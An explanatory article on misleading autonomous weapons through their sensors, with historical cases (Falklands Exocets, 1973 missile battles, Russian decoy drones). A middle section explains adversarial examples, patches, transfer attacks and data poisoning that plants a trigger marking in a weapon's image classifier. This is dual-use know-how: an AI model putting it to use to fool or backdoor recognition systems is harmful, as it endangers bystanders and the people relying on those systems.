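# Deceiving autonomous weapons through their sensors, and the risk to systems at sea and in the air

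## How an autonomous weapon finds a target and how it can be misled

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. It compares what its sensors detect with a description of the target that people wrote, or a computer model learned, before launch. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a news release on treaty talks, lists cameras, radar signatures and heat shapes among the inputs to such weapons. A signature is the set of radar, heat, sound or visual features by which a sensor recognises an object. An enemy who can copy, alter or suppress a signature can change what the weapon attacks without touching the weapon. Navies used radar decoys to mislead guided missiles in this way decades before weapons used machine learning.

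### Which weapons count as autonomous

States have no binding, internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, but the most cited definitions are similar. United States policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, covers a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, describes weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) compares these definitions and points out that there is no authoritative account of what "selecting" a target involves.

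The gap matters even for old weapons. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. It searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires, and checks the result without operator input, so it fits the American definition. But according to Sari, the United Kingdom held in 2018 that Phalanx only detects targets within parameters its controller has set, and does not both detect and select them through its own reasoning.

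States have argued over how to define autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In November 2024, a draft from the convention's group of governmental experts covered systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By the end of 2025, the group's working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), joined the three functions with "and", so a system had to perform all three to qualify. The group adopted its final report in September 2026. Hours before adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair called the relevant paragraph "a working characterization" based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. Human Rights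 Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability and reliability, two properties that deception directly attacks. In November, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the convention's members gave themselves two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

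A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets a human has selected, though it may guide itself to them. In an example from the experts' chair, personnel who have identified a particular enemy formation have selected the targets, but if they name only a class of object and the system works out which objects in the area belong to it, the system has selected them.

| Weapon | What people fix before launch | What the weapon does by itself | Usual class |
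|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb or cruise missile that flies to coordinates | The exact place | Navigates | Guided, with no target selection |
| Homing missile | The individual target | Finds that target again and steers onto it | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone with self-guided final approach | The object, which an operator picks on a video image | Keeps the object in view and closes on it, even if the radio link fails | Semi-autonomous |
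| Close-in ship defence such as Phalanx | The parameters of a threat, and when to switch the system on | Detects, evaluates, tracks and fires, with a human supervising | Autonomous on the American wording; disputed by the United Kingdom |
| Loitering munition such as Harpy | A search area and a library of hostile radar emissions | Searches, matches an emission and attacks its source | Autonomous |

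A weapon can move along this scale without any change to its hardware. An operator normally fires a homing missile expecting it to lock on to one known target. But the operator can also widen the release settings so that the missile's seeker (the sensor and processor that find the target and steer the missile towards it) may lock on to any target of a given class within a search area. Sari notes that the missile then begins to resemble a loitering munition.

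Claims of greater autonomy should be read with care. A United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions were used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020, and described them as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari observes that this account, even taken at face value, does not establish that the munition carried out the whole process of developing and validating targets on board. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that loitering weapons were the only offensive type then known to acquire and engage targets autonomously. Most of the other systems that could do so were defensive and worked under human supervision, for situations in which a person could not react in time.

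A weapon's place on the scale also determines whom or what a deceiver must fool. Before a semi-autonomous weapon is launched, someone examines a particular object and judges it to be a target, so the deceiver must either fool that person or divert the seeker afterwards. Nobody has examined the individual object that an autonomous weapon attacks, so the deceiver only has to cause a false match.

### One engagement through the targeting chain

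The targeting chain is the sequence of steps from sensing through detection, classification and tracking to the decision to fire. In a NATO headquarters, before this chain begins, staff locate candidate targets, check the accuracy of the intelligence and the credibility of its sources, and review whether each target is lawful. Just before firing, crews confirm that the object in front of them is the one the staff approved. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only the final part of this work for the foreseeable future. The weapon scans, compares, and treats a positive match as both validation and approval of the target. He considers the credibility of sources hard to assess automatically, though that assessment might expose a decoy.

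Suppose a navy launches an armed drone to search a stretch of coastal water for one class of missile boat. The drone navigates by satellite and carries a radar and an infrared camera.

False input can first enter before take-off, when people set the search area, time limit and target profile, and engineers train the recognition software on images of the boats. Bad intelligence can put the search area in the wrong place, and bad training images can cause the software to misidentify boats. Once the drone is airborne, a counterfeit satellite signal can shift its estimate of its own position, so that it searches the wrong water. It can then strike the wrong vessel even if every later step works perfectly.

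Over the search area, the weapon's sensors turn radar echoes and heat into numbers. A boat's crew can weaken its signal with covers or smoke, or set out reflectors and heaters that create signals elsewhere. The software then uses a threshold to separate objects from the sea. A low threshold lets in wave crests and birds, while a high one misses small boats, and a deceiver can exploit either setting.

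Classification gives each detected object a label, usually with a score. Tracking then joins successive detections into one moving object and predicts where it will be at the next detection. A decoy can mislead tracking without closely resembling a boat. If it starts near the boat and drifts away while giving the stronger return, the track may follow the decoy. The decision to fire is often the simplest step, a set of rules such as "right label, score above the limit, inside the area". These rules use the label and track rather than the original echo, so an oddity in the echo that would have made a radar operator suspicious may not affect the decision. During the final approach, the seeker sees less of the surroundings and has only seconds left, so a decoy released late has few other objects to compete with.

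Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, follows a shorter version of the chain. It flies over a predefined area, compares radar emissions with its library of hostile ones, and commits to an attack when it finds a match, without further human confirmation. If a radar crew stops transmitting, Harpy has no signal from that radar to match. A deceiver can also create a false match at a chosen location by using a transmitter that reproduces a hostile emission.

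### What the deceiver wants

People who try to mislead a weapon pursue five different aims, and a method that serves one may do nothing for another.

- Hiding a target: the weapon fails to detect a real object, or its software dismisses the object as background.
- Inventing a target: the weapon detects and accepts something that has no military value, or an object that does not exist at all.
- Changing a target's apparent identity: the weapon detects a real object and gives it the wrong label, for instance a fishing vessel's label for a missile boat.
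- Diverting the weapon: the weapon goes to the wrong place, because its navigation is false or because its seeker has transferred to something else.
- Exhausting its ammunition: the weapon, or the battery of weapons, spends its limited shots on things that do not matter.

Hiding is difficult because it has to work for the whole search, and one clear look from a bad angle can reveal the target. A false target has to fool the weapon only once, for long enough to affect what it does. Exhausting a weapon's ammunition requires the least deception. A ship's crew may suspect that most incoming objects are cheap decoys and still have to fire at all of them, because letting a real missile through would be so damaging. The weapon may even classify most objects correctly and still run out of ammunition.

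A deceiver might use a false identity to make a warship look harmless, or to make a harmless ship look hostile and gain from the attack that follows. A defender would be less likely to expect the second deception.

One device often serves several aims. A ship's decoy creates a false target, diverts the missile that follows it and uses up one of the attacker's rounds.

### Jamming, hacking and ordinary error

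Jamming floods a sensor or radio link with noise so that it receives nothing useful. Spoofing sends a counterfeit signal that the receiver processes as genuine. A jammed receiver can usually detect that it has lost the signal, so designers can program a response, such as breaking off the attack or falling back on inertial navigation (dead reckoning from the weapon's own motion sensors). Spoofing doesn't trigger that response, because the receiver detects no fault. An enemy may also combine the two by jamming a seeker until it loses its target, then presenting a decoy when it searches again.

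Hacking changes a weapon's software, stored data or commands, and requires access through a network, a supplier or a maintenance port. An attacker can deceive a weapon without that access, because its sensors are built to accept signals from outside. The weapon can then select the wrong target even though its software is exactly as the manufacturer delivered it and has no bugs in the usual sense.

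An autonomous weapon can mistake its target without anyone deceiving it. Automated target recognition has existed since the 1970s, and Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that its performance fell rapidly as surroundings became more cluttered and the weather worsened. Deceivers exploit the same weaknesses, so when a weapon strikes the wrong object on a hazy day beside a busy harbour, the wreck may not show whether the mistake was deliberately caused. The frequency of failures is a better clue than any single one, because an enemy who has found a weakness will exploit it repeatedly, whereas haze occurs regardless of anyone's plans.

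### Why a trained classifier fails on changes a person would ignore

Many seekers compare a signal with a short list of features that engineers chose, such as the frequency and pulse pattern of a radar. A counterfeit must reproduce those features to pass as the real thing. A trained classifier instead uses a rule derived from thousands of labelled images. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until it labels most of the images correctly. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen still called machine learning in weapons experimental, with basic problems of predictability. Nine years later Sari describes it as the technology that lets weapons recognise targets in more changeable surroundings, and expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of target as a result.

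Training reinforces any feature that helps the model classify the training images. A person recognises a boat by its hull, mast and wake. The model may use those too, but it may also rely on features people do not notice, such as faint textures or the contrast between neighbouring pixels, that happened to occur with boats in the training set. Altering these features without touching the hull can change the model's label even though a person still sees the same boat. An input altered on purpose to produce a wrong output is called an adversarial example.

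The attack has a compact mathematical form. Let x be the image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f be the model, so that f(x) is its label. The attacker looks for a small change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with no pixel changing by more than a limit ε.

Any wrong label satisfies this version, which is enough for an attacker who wants to hide a missile boat. Making the boat pass for a fishing vessel is harder, because f(x + d) must equal the label "fishing vessel".

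A simple model shows why a small d can be enough. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and labels the image "missile boat" whenever the total is above zero. The image has 10,000 pixels, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. The unaltered image scores +1.5, so the model labels it "missile boat" by a fairly comfortable margin.

The attacker now shifts each pixel by 0.02 in the worst direction, darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Every shift therefore lowers the score. A single pixel lowers it by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 on average, which is negligible, but there are 10,000 of them:

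0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.

The score falls from +1.5 to −0.5, which flips the label. A shift of 0.02 is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, and most viewers would see no difference. Any shift over 0.015 would have taken the score below zero.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes this model's score. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.02 with equal probability, and the weights are all about the same size, the effects largely cancel. The score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth of the change the attacker achieved. A classifier can therefore pass extensive tests with noisy sensors and still fail when an opponent chooses the direction of the noise.

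Modern image classifiers' scores respond roughly linearly to a small enough change in the image, even though the classifiers are far from linear overall. For such a change, the gradient (the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes) takes the place of a linear classifier's weights. An attacker can use the gradient to alter the image in several small steps, recalculating it each time.

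Attacks are harder outside the laboratory because an enemy can seldom edit the pixels inside a drone's camera. The attacker has to place the alteration on or near the object, for example as an adversarial patch, which is a printed or painted pattern computed to fool a model. The alteration also has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. If no human checks the picture, a garish pattern works as well as an invisible one, because subtlety only helps to hide the attack from a human.

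Some inputs mislead a model without anyone having calculated how to fool it. An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the data the model was trained on, which makes the output unreliable. A simple classifier has no label for unfamiliar objects, so it picks one of the labels it has, sometimes with a high score. A crew that covers a boat in odd materials may find such an input by trial and error, without knowing anything about the model.

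### What the attacker has to know

The calculation with the 10,000 pixels assumed that the attacker knew every weight in the model and could therefore compute the most damaging change directly. Researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and has to infer from many trials which changes lower the score. An attacker may be able to run thousands of trials on a commercial image-recognition service, but can run very few on an enemy weapon, where the only visible output may be whether the weapon attacked.

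That makes transfer the more plausible route in war. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar images, or takes a publicly available one, prepares an adversarial example against it and then uses that example against the weapon. This often works, because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on some of the same faint features. It also often fails, because the weapon's model may have a different structure, different training images, or input from an infrared camera rather than the ordinary photographs the attacker used. Success against a substitute is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a particular weapon, unless tests have shown that attacks transfer between the two.

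Keeping the model secret helps the weapon's owner, though perhaps less than it seems to. Opponents collect weapons that crash. An opponent who recovers a working drone can test it as often as they like, and one who extracts its software has full (white-box) access to the model. If the manufacturer built the recognition software on a public model, the opponent can start developing attacks on that model without capturing a weapon. The owner can retrain the software, which may spoil an attack tuned to the old version, but must then update every copy in service.

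All the attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters what the finished model receives but not the model itself. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model makes errors the attacker chose. If someone added images of missile boats with a particular deck marking to the training set and labelled them "fishing vessel", the model might learn to treat the marking as proof that a boat is harmless. It would still recognise unmarked boats correctly, so ordinary acceptance tests could miss the flaw. Poisoning may require a break-in at the developer, which makes it similar to hacking, but a break-in is not always necessary. When armed forces train their models on footage from the front, the enemy can anticipate this and may stage scenes for them to record.

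## Anti-ship missiles lured by radar decoys: the Falklands, 1982

Navies have misled radar-homing anti-ship missiles since the 1970s. Apart from torpedoes that steer towards propeller noise, these missiles were the first widely used weapons that could find a ship on their own. They became well known in October 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles.

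The French-built Exocet, which Argentina used against Britain in the 1982 Falklands War, shows how autonomous such a missile is. According to *The Exocet Threat*, an online account of the missile's role in the war, the launching aircraft gave the missile a target's coordinates and then left. The missile flew just above the waves towards that point with its own radar off, so chaff (clouds of reflecting strips) could not divert it. Near the end it switched on its radar and searched an area large enough to include anywhere the target could have gone.

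The Exocet counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot had picked a target, but that target was an echo on a screen, perhaps 30 miles away. The missile carried only a position, a search zone and a rough target size, which weren't enough to identify a particular ship. If the zone held several ships, the missile's own rules determined which one it hit. Crews can fire some anti-ship missiles, such as the American Harpoon, along a bearing without specifying a range, and those missiles attack the first suitable ship they find. This is closer to full autonomy and resembles the widened seeker settings that Sari describes.

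### How a radar seeker locks on, and what chaff does to it

An active radar seeker transmits short pulses and times their echoes to measure distance. A ship five nautical miles away returns an echo after about 62 millionths of a second. The antenna sweeps from side to side, so the seeker also measures the direction of each echo. It discards echoes weaker than a set threshold and selects one of the rest by a rule, such as taking the strongest or the one nearest the target's expected position.

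Once the seeker locks onto a target, it stops searching and accepts only echoes from a narrow range of distances around the target, called the range gate. The gate moves with the target, and the missile steers to keep the echo centred. The gate excludes echoes from most of the sea and most other ships, but the seeker cannot detect whether the object inside the gate is still the original target.

A ship's crew can use chaff before or after this point. Distraction chaff goes up early and well away from the ship, so that the seeker finds a large false target when it first searches. Seduction chaff is for a seeker that has already locked on. The crew fires it close to the ship, so that both echoes fall inside the gate. Suppose the cloud returns three times as much energy as the ship and lies 200 metres from it. A seeker that steers for the strength-weighted centre of the two aims at a point

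200 × 3 / (3 + 1) = 150 metres

from the ship. The ship then steams away while the cloud drifts with the wind. When they are too far apart for the gate to hold both, the gate tends to stay with the stronger echo.

Turning the ship's bow or stern toward the missile also helps. The ship then usually returns a weaker echo than it would side-on, so the chaff's echo is relatively stronger.

Chaff cannot stop a missile, however. After flying through the cloud, the missile still has fuel and a live warhead, and it searches for a target again if its program allows.

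### The attack of 25 May

The Atlantic Conveyor was a container ship that the British government had requisitioned to carry aircraft and stores to the Falklands. By 25 May her Harrier jets had flown off, and she was sailing with the aircraft carriers HMS Hermes and HMS Invincible until she could unload her helicopters that night. *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (Brooks, 2022) gives the fullest reconstruction of what followed, drawing on ships' logs, witnesses and the report of the official board of inquiry. Brooks served aboard the ship and survived the attack.

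The ship had no chaff launchers, which Brooks attributes to the hurried conversion. According to a 2007 newspaper report quoted by the British defence blog Think Defence, government lawyers feared it was illegal to fit weapon systems to a merchant ship.

Two Argentine Super Étendard jets took off at 17:30 GMT with two of the country's last three air-launched Exocets. They refuelled in the air, which British intelligence had believed they could not do, and approached from the north-west. They climbed briefly twice to use their radar. On the second climb, the pilots detected two large ships behind a smaller one and chose the largest. They released the missiles within 30 miles of it and turned for home.

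British ships had detected the jets' radar by then. The frigate HMS Ambuscade, which lay between the aircraft and the carriers, fired three rounds of distraction chaff from its gun. Hermes turned towards the threat and fired seduction chaff. At 19:40, Hermes ordered the Atlantic Conveyor to turn to port onto a course of 040 degrees. The missiles flew about ten miles a minute, and their seekers came on some five miles from Hermes's expected position, with roughly half a minute left to fly.

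Brooks thinks the seekers probably locked briefly onto one of the chaff clouds. Operators aboard Hermes reported a lock on their ship. The missiles passed through the chaff and gun smoke astern of Ambuscade and came out heading for Hermes. A lookout on Hermes's bridge then watched one swerve away and hit the Atlantic Conveyor.

Fire spread through cargo decks full of fuel and munitions, and the crew abandoned ship 25 minutes after the attack. Twelve of the 149 people aboard died, three on the ship and nine after entering the water. Think Defence lists ten helicopters among the losses, including three heavy-lift Chinooks. The troops who had been due to fly across East Falkland mostly walked instead.

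### What the inquiry supports

The board of inquiry found that two missiles hit the ship's port quarter, the left side towards the stern, 10 to 12 feet above the waterline. *F47 HMS Coventry MV Atlantic Conveyor sunk*, a history of the day's losses, says that only one missile hit and that little is known about what happened to the second. The inquiry's account is better supported, because sailors aboard HMS Brilliant tracked both missiles on a single television monitor until they struck.

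Accounts also differ on which ship the pilots were aiming at. According to a situation report sent from Hermes that evening, which the archive lists under the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands* papers, both missiles were fired at Hermes. The British commander, Admiral Woodward, later wrote that the pilots had probably fired at Ambuscade, the first warship they came across. Brooks's plot puts Ambuscade and Hermes on nearly the same line from the aircraft, which would explain why both captains thought their own ship was the target. Hermes seems the more likely target, since the pilots reported choosing the largest of three contacts.

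Woodward's memoir says the Atlantic Conveyor's captain ordered the turn himself, to put her strong stern towards the missiles, but the inquiry records a direct order from Hermes. A course of 130 degrees would have pointed her stern at the threat, and Brooks suggests that somebody mistakenly changed "port 40 degrees" to "port to 040". Another possibility is that Hermes deliberately used her as a spare target. Woodward denied this when Brooks asked him, and *Modelling the Argentine Exocet Attack of 25th May 1982*, a website based on the same research, reports that nobody familiar with the task force's methods believed it.

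Brooks argues that the turn exposed the ship's side and so drew the missiles. The geometry only partly supports this. The inquiry described her as "passing through approximately 90 degrees" at impact, while Brooks, judging by the drift of the smoke, puts her heading close to 040. Her crew saw the missiles approach from 150 degrees to the left of the bow. If she was heading 090, that is a compass bearing of 300, close to the 310 on which the British had detected the jets. If she was heading 040, it is 250, which fits badly. On the inquiry's figure, she was about 30 degrees off stern-on. At that angle, a ship 212 metres long and 28 wide presents a width of some 130 metres, compared with 28 from directly astern. But width is only a rough guide to the strength of a radar echo, and the seekers locked on to her some seconds before impact, when she was probably nearer to stern-on. The turn may well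 have made her a more likely target, although she was far from broadside.

The conclusion that chaff caused the diversion is also an inference, because no one recorded what the seekers were doing, but the evidence for it is reasonably good. Brooks reports that the Ministry of Defence's *Exocet Attack, 25th May*, a secret paper for the prime minister, reached the same conclusion within about a week, and several witnesses saw a late change of course. In Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, the minister was more guarded, saying that ships had fired chaff and that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area. The website of Ambuscade's former crew says only that her chaff "may have diverted" a missile. The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict* catalogue still lists some of the inquiry's witness statements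 as closed, so the record could still change.

### Diversion onto a third party

Ambuscade's chaff most probably protected her but moved the danger to another ship. The missiles missed both Ambuscade and Hermes and hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a large ship that had no decoys of its own and that neither side had chosen as a target.

The danger to other ships depends largely on the size of the search zone. A ship at 28 knots can move 1.4 nautical miles in any direction during a missile's three-minute flight, so the zone must extend at least that far. Every other vessel inside it is a possible target if the first lock fails. A slower weapon, or one sent to look for a class of ship over a wide area, has far more possible targets. In those cases, neither the deceiver nor the people who launched the weapon can know where it will go next.

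Five days later, on 30 May, an Exocet aimed at the carriers locked onto the frigate HMS Avenger. According to the Royal Naval Association's *30 May*, chaff deceived the missile and it fell harmlessly into the sea between Avenger and the destroyer HMS Exeter, though other accounts credit Avenger's gun. HMS Sheffield had fired no chaff when an Exocet hit her on 4 May, killing 20 people. Cobain's (2017) report on the declassified inquiry into her loss describes officers "mesmerised" by the approaching missiles who failed to raise the alarm. A decoy is useful only to a crew that has warning, and a naval staff minute written after her loss, the Ministry of Defence's *Countermeasures to Exocet*, lists early warning as a necessity alongside chaff and jamming by helicopter.

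Chaff can also mislead a weapon on the defender's own side. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces in Kuwait launched two Silkworm missiles at the battleship USS Missouri, which fired chaff. The Phalanx gun on her escort, the frigate USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It engaged the chaff, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri. A British destroyer shot down the one Silkworm that threatened her.

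### The missile battles of 1973

Chaff and jamming had a much clearer success nine years before the Falklands. In October 1973, Israel fought Syria and Egypt at sea, and the two sides fired 101 missiles in five battles. Isegoria's *To this day, most warships have little staying power* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a history of missile combat, describes the effect of the fighting on the Syrian and Egyptian flotillas as devastating. The Israelis suffered no harm. Histories usually count a little over 50 of the missiles as Syrian and Egyptian Styx and the rest as Israeli Gabriels, which would mean that none of the Styx hit.

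The first battle took place off the Syrian port of Latakia on 7 October. It was the first between missile boats and the first naval battle in which a fleet used electronic deception. Five Israeli vessels sank all five Syrian vessels they fought. On the night of 8 October, six Israeli boats met four Egyptian ones off Baltim, near the Nile Delta. The Egyptian missiles missed, and the Israelis sank three of the boats in about forty minutes.

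The Israeli plan depended on deception because a Styx could fly roughly twice as far as a Gabriel. The Israeli boats had to survive the enemy's first missiles before they could fire back, so they jammed the missiles' seekers and fired chaff as they closed the distance. Their opponents had few means of deceiving a Gabriel, which was harder to deceive anyway because it homed on reflections from the launching boat's radar, with a crew watching the target.

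These figures do not isolate the effect of chaff. Jamming may have defeated some of the Styx missiles, and others might have missed small, fast boats even without countermeasures, because the missile was designed to attack larger ships. The advantage also did not last. Schulte (1994), in *An analysis of the historical effectiveness of anti-ship cruise missiles*, calculated hit rates from past combat, and the Center for Maritime Strategy, an American research group, quotes his finding that the trend between 1967 and 1991 favoured the missile. The Israelis seem to have succeeded because their decoys were new and the Styx's seeker dated from the 1950s.

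### Seekers and decoys since 1982

Missile designers have concentrated on how a chaff cloud differs from a ship. A cloud quickly slows to the speed of the wind, which a radar can detect by measuring small shifts in the frequency of its echoes. A radar that measures distance finely can also compare an object's length and structure with a ship's, whereas an older seeker registered only one large echo. Many seekers can steer towards a jammer, so a ship that jams from its own mast risks guiding the missile in. More accurate navigation also lets a missile search a smaller zone.

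Ship designers responded with decoys that behave more like ships. Inflatable reflectors float on the sea and give a solid echo that does not thin out as chaff does. Active decoys receive the seeker's pulse and transmit a stronger copy. Nulka, an active decoy used by the Australian, American and Canadian navies, is a small rocket that hovers and moves away from the ship as it transmits, so the false target travels at a believable speed. Because the decoy is separate from the ship, a missile that steers towards its signal flies away from the crew. The Royal Navy has ordered launchers that swivel to aim a decoy, so the ship does not have to turn first.

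The newest anti-ship missiles in service in 2025 and 2026 rely less on radar, or do without it. The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile uses an infrared camera and compares the image with a stored library of ships. The American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile adds a receiver that detects ships' radar transmissions, and its maker says it can pick one particular ship out of a group. Chaff alone has no effect on an infrared camera, so a crew now needs decoys that also match the ship's heat and shape, or smoke that blocks infrared to hide the ship. This is making naval decoys more elaborate, while many of the drones that imitate aircraft to draw fire from air defences remain cheap.

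It is hard to tell who is ahead, because navies seldom publish results and those from combat are ambiguous. When missiles from Yemen approached the destroyer USS Mason in October 2016, the ship fired interceptors and launched a Nulka decoy. The missiles fell into the sea, and American officials could not say at first whether the ship's defences had stopped them.

A seeker that recognises ships more reliably should be less likely to hit a container ship. But designers must still choose what the missile does when its target vanishes or turns out to be a decoy. If it searches again, it may find the real target or lock on to a bystander, as the Exocets probably did. Making it dive into the sea instead avoids that risk, but lets the enemy defeat it with a single convincing decoy.

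## Decoy drones against air defences

Ships use chaff and floating reflectors as decoys against incoming missiles, but attackers can use decoys too. Since 2024, Russia has launched cheap, mostly unarmed drones at Ukraine alongside armed ones so that the defenders spend time and ammunition on both. The decoys imitate the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2 and that usually carries 50 kilograms of explosive.

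The campaign shows how little a radar may reveal about an incoming drone, and software that takes over the decision to fire will often work from the same radar data. The campaign doesn't directly test an autonomous weapon, though, because people still make many of the firing decisions in Ukraine's air defences.

### How a small aircraft can look like a large one

A radar estimates an object's apparent size, called its radar cross-section, from the strength of its echo. Shape and material can affect this as much as real size does. The Gerbera, one of Russia's two main decoys, is typically made of foam plastic and plywood and weighs less than 20 kilograms, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Russia modified Iran's Shahed-136 drones and what it means for Ukraine*. These materials reflect radar weakly, so without something to strengthen its echo, a Gerbera would probably look too faint to pass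 for a Shahed.

The Gerbera and the other main type, the Parodiya, therefore carry a Luneburg lens. This is a ball that focuses incoming radar waves on its far side, where a reflecting layer sends them back the way they came. The lens gives a strong echo over a wide range of angles, whereas a flat metal plate gives one only when it squarely faces the radar. Air forces fit similar reflectors to stealth aircraft in peacetime so that their own controllers can see them. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence says the Parodiya is much smaller and cheaper than a Shahed and cannot strike, but looks similar to one on Ukrainian radar (Romanenko, 2024, *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine says Russia deploys decoy drones with foreign-made details*).

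The lens imitates only the strength of a Shahed's radar echo, so the drone must also fly like a Shahed. An air-defence commander quoted in Gwara Media's *Russia shifts to massive waves of drone strikes, overwhelming Ukrainian air defense* says the Parodiya flies at a similar speed, and that radars may show three or four drones flying together as one. A radar that measured an object's length or the flicker of its propeller might expose the decoy, because a lens imitates neither.

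The American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, or MALD, imitates these finer features too. It is a small jet-powered missile, under three metres long, that an aircraft releases ahead of a raid. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the programme in 1995 and first flew the decoy in 1999, according to its *Miniature Air-Launched Decoy*. BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* explains that the decoy receives the radar's pulses and returns altered copies that make it seem longer, add the flicker of a jet engine's blades, and vary in strength as a large airframe's echo would. MALD's design is classified, so BGR bases this account on a Boeing patent for comparable technology, and the real system may differ in detail.

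The Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD) is meant to make enemy air defences treat it as a viable target, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. In 2011 the office judged it effective in combat but too unreliable for service. DOT&E's *Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD) and MALD-Jammer (MALD-J)* later reported improved reliability for MALD-J, a version that also jams radars. The Air Force has bought only this version since 2012. Ukraine's air force also uses MALD.

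### How many of Russia's drones are decoys

*Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation from November 2024, traces the Russian plan to late 2022. Its main source, an unnamed person familiar with the production, said that a factory at Alabuga in Tatarstan was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. If so, it was making about 300 armed drones a month. Ukrainian intelligence estimated that about half of the more than 2,000 drones launched that October were decoys, which leaves roughly a thousand armed ones, so the factory can't have been the only supplier of armed drones.

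Figures improved from 8 September 2025, when Ukrainian officials began to publish the approximate number of strike drones in each attack. Anokhin (2026) used these numbers in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, written for the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. By that count, decoys made up about 40% of launches in the last quarter of 2025. The air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, gave the same share on television in October, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.

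The share varies from night to night. Anokhin observes that it tends to rise in mass attacks, while in small, targeted ones it can fall to 20%. His data for four large attacks in December 2025 give the following picture:

| Night | Drones launched | Strike drones | Decoys' share of launches | Hits | Hits per 100 strike drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 December | 653 | 300 | 54% | 60 | 20 |
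| 12–13 December | 465 | 270 | 42% | 48 | 18 |
| 22–23 December | 635 | 400 | 37% | 39 | 10 |
| 26–27 December | 519 | 300 | 42% | 25 | 8 |

The night with the most decoys also had the highest hit rate, but four nights are too few to establish a connection, and two nights with the same share of decoys had very different results. Hits rose from 3% of launches in January 2025 to 17% in December. Anokhin attributes the rise to targets closer to the front, antennas that resist jamming, video links that let operators steer drones in flight, and the constant large numbers of drones.

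Large attacks had lower hit rates than small ones. On some days with 100 to 200 launches, 40 to 50% of all the drones hit something, whereas in some of the largest attacks only about 5% did. If saturation mainly helped the drones themselves, large attacks would probably have higher hit rates. The rates are lower partly because large attacks often reach deep into the country, which gives defenders more time. Large attacks also usually include missiles, and Anokhin considers the drones' more important task to be wearing down the defences so that these much more expensive missiles get through, a benefit that hit rates for drones alone don't measure.

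Estimates for early 2026 are only slightly lower. The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) counted 5,059 long-range drones in February. About 37% were not of the Shahed type, and most of those were Gerberas. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports an open-source estimate for May that put decoys at 30 to 40%.

The share may have fallen by the autumn. Ukraine's General Staff counted 6,473 Shahed-type strike drones in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* gives the air force's total for the month as at least 8,740. These counts imply that about a quarter were other types, though the two bodies may have counted differently. More than 4,000 of that month's drones were jet-powered, and some jet models reach 600 kilometres an hour.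 A propeller-driven foam decoy can't pass for a jet drone at full speed, so the Gerbera and Parodiya now protect a smaller part of the force.

### The cost of a decoy and the cost of shooting it down

Published prices vary widely. The Associated Press gives an estimate of $50,000 for an armed drone, while *Drone Saturation*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a range of $20,000 to $50,000. An essay in the defence journal War on the Rocks puts the Russian decoys below $10,000. Its author, who fought in Ukraine, has a commercial interest in the subject because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives $2,000 to $3,000 for a Gerbera decoy and $50,000 to $70,000 for an armed Shahed.

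A Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars, so firing one at a decoy is a very bad exchange. But Ukraine brings down many drones with guns, helicopters, jamming and other means. The CSIS paper judges that Ukraine had kept the overall exchange of costs in its favour, although it had used up expensive Western missiles in doing so. Those missiles are slow to replace, and nothing cheaper stops a ballistic missile, so running short of them can do more harm than the expense of firing them.

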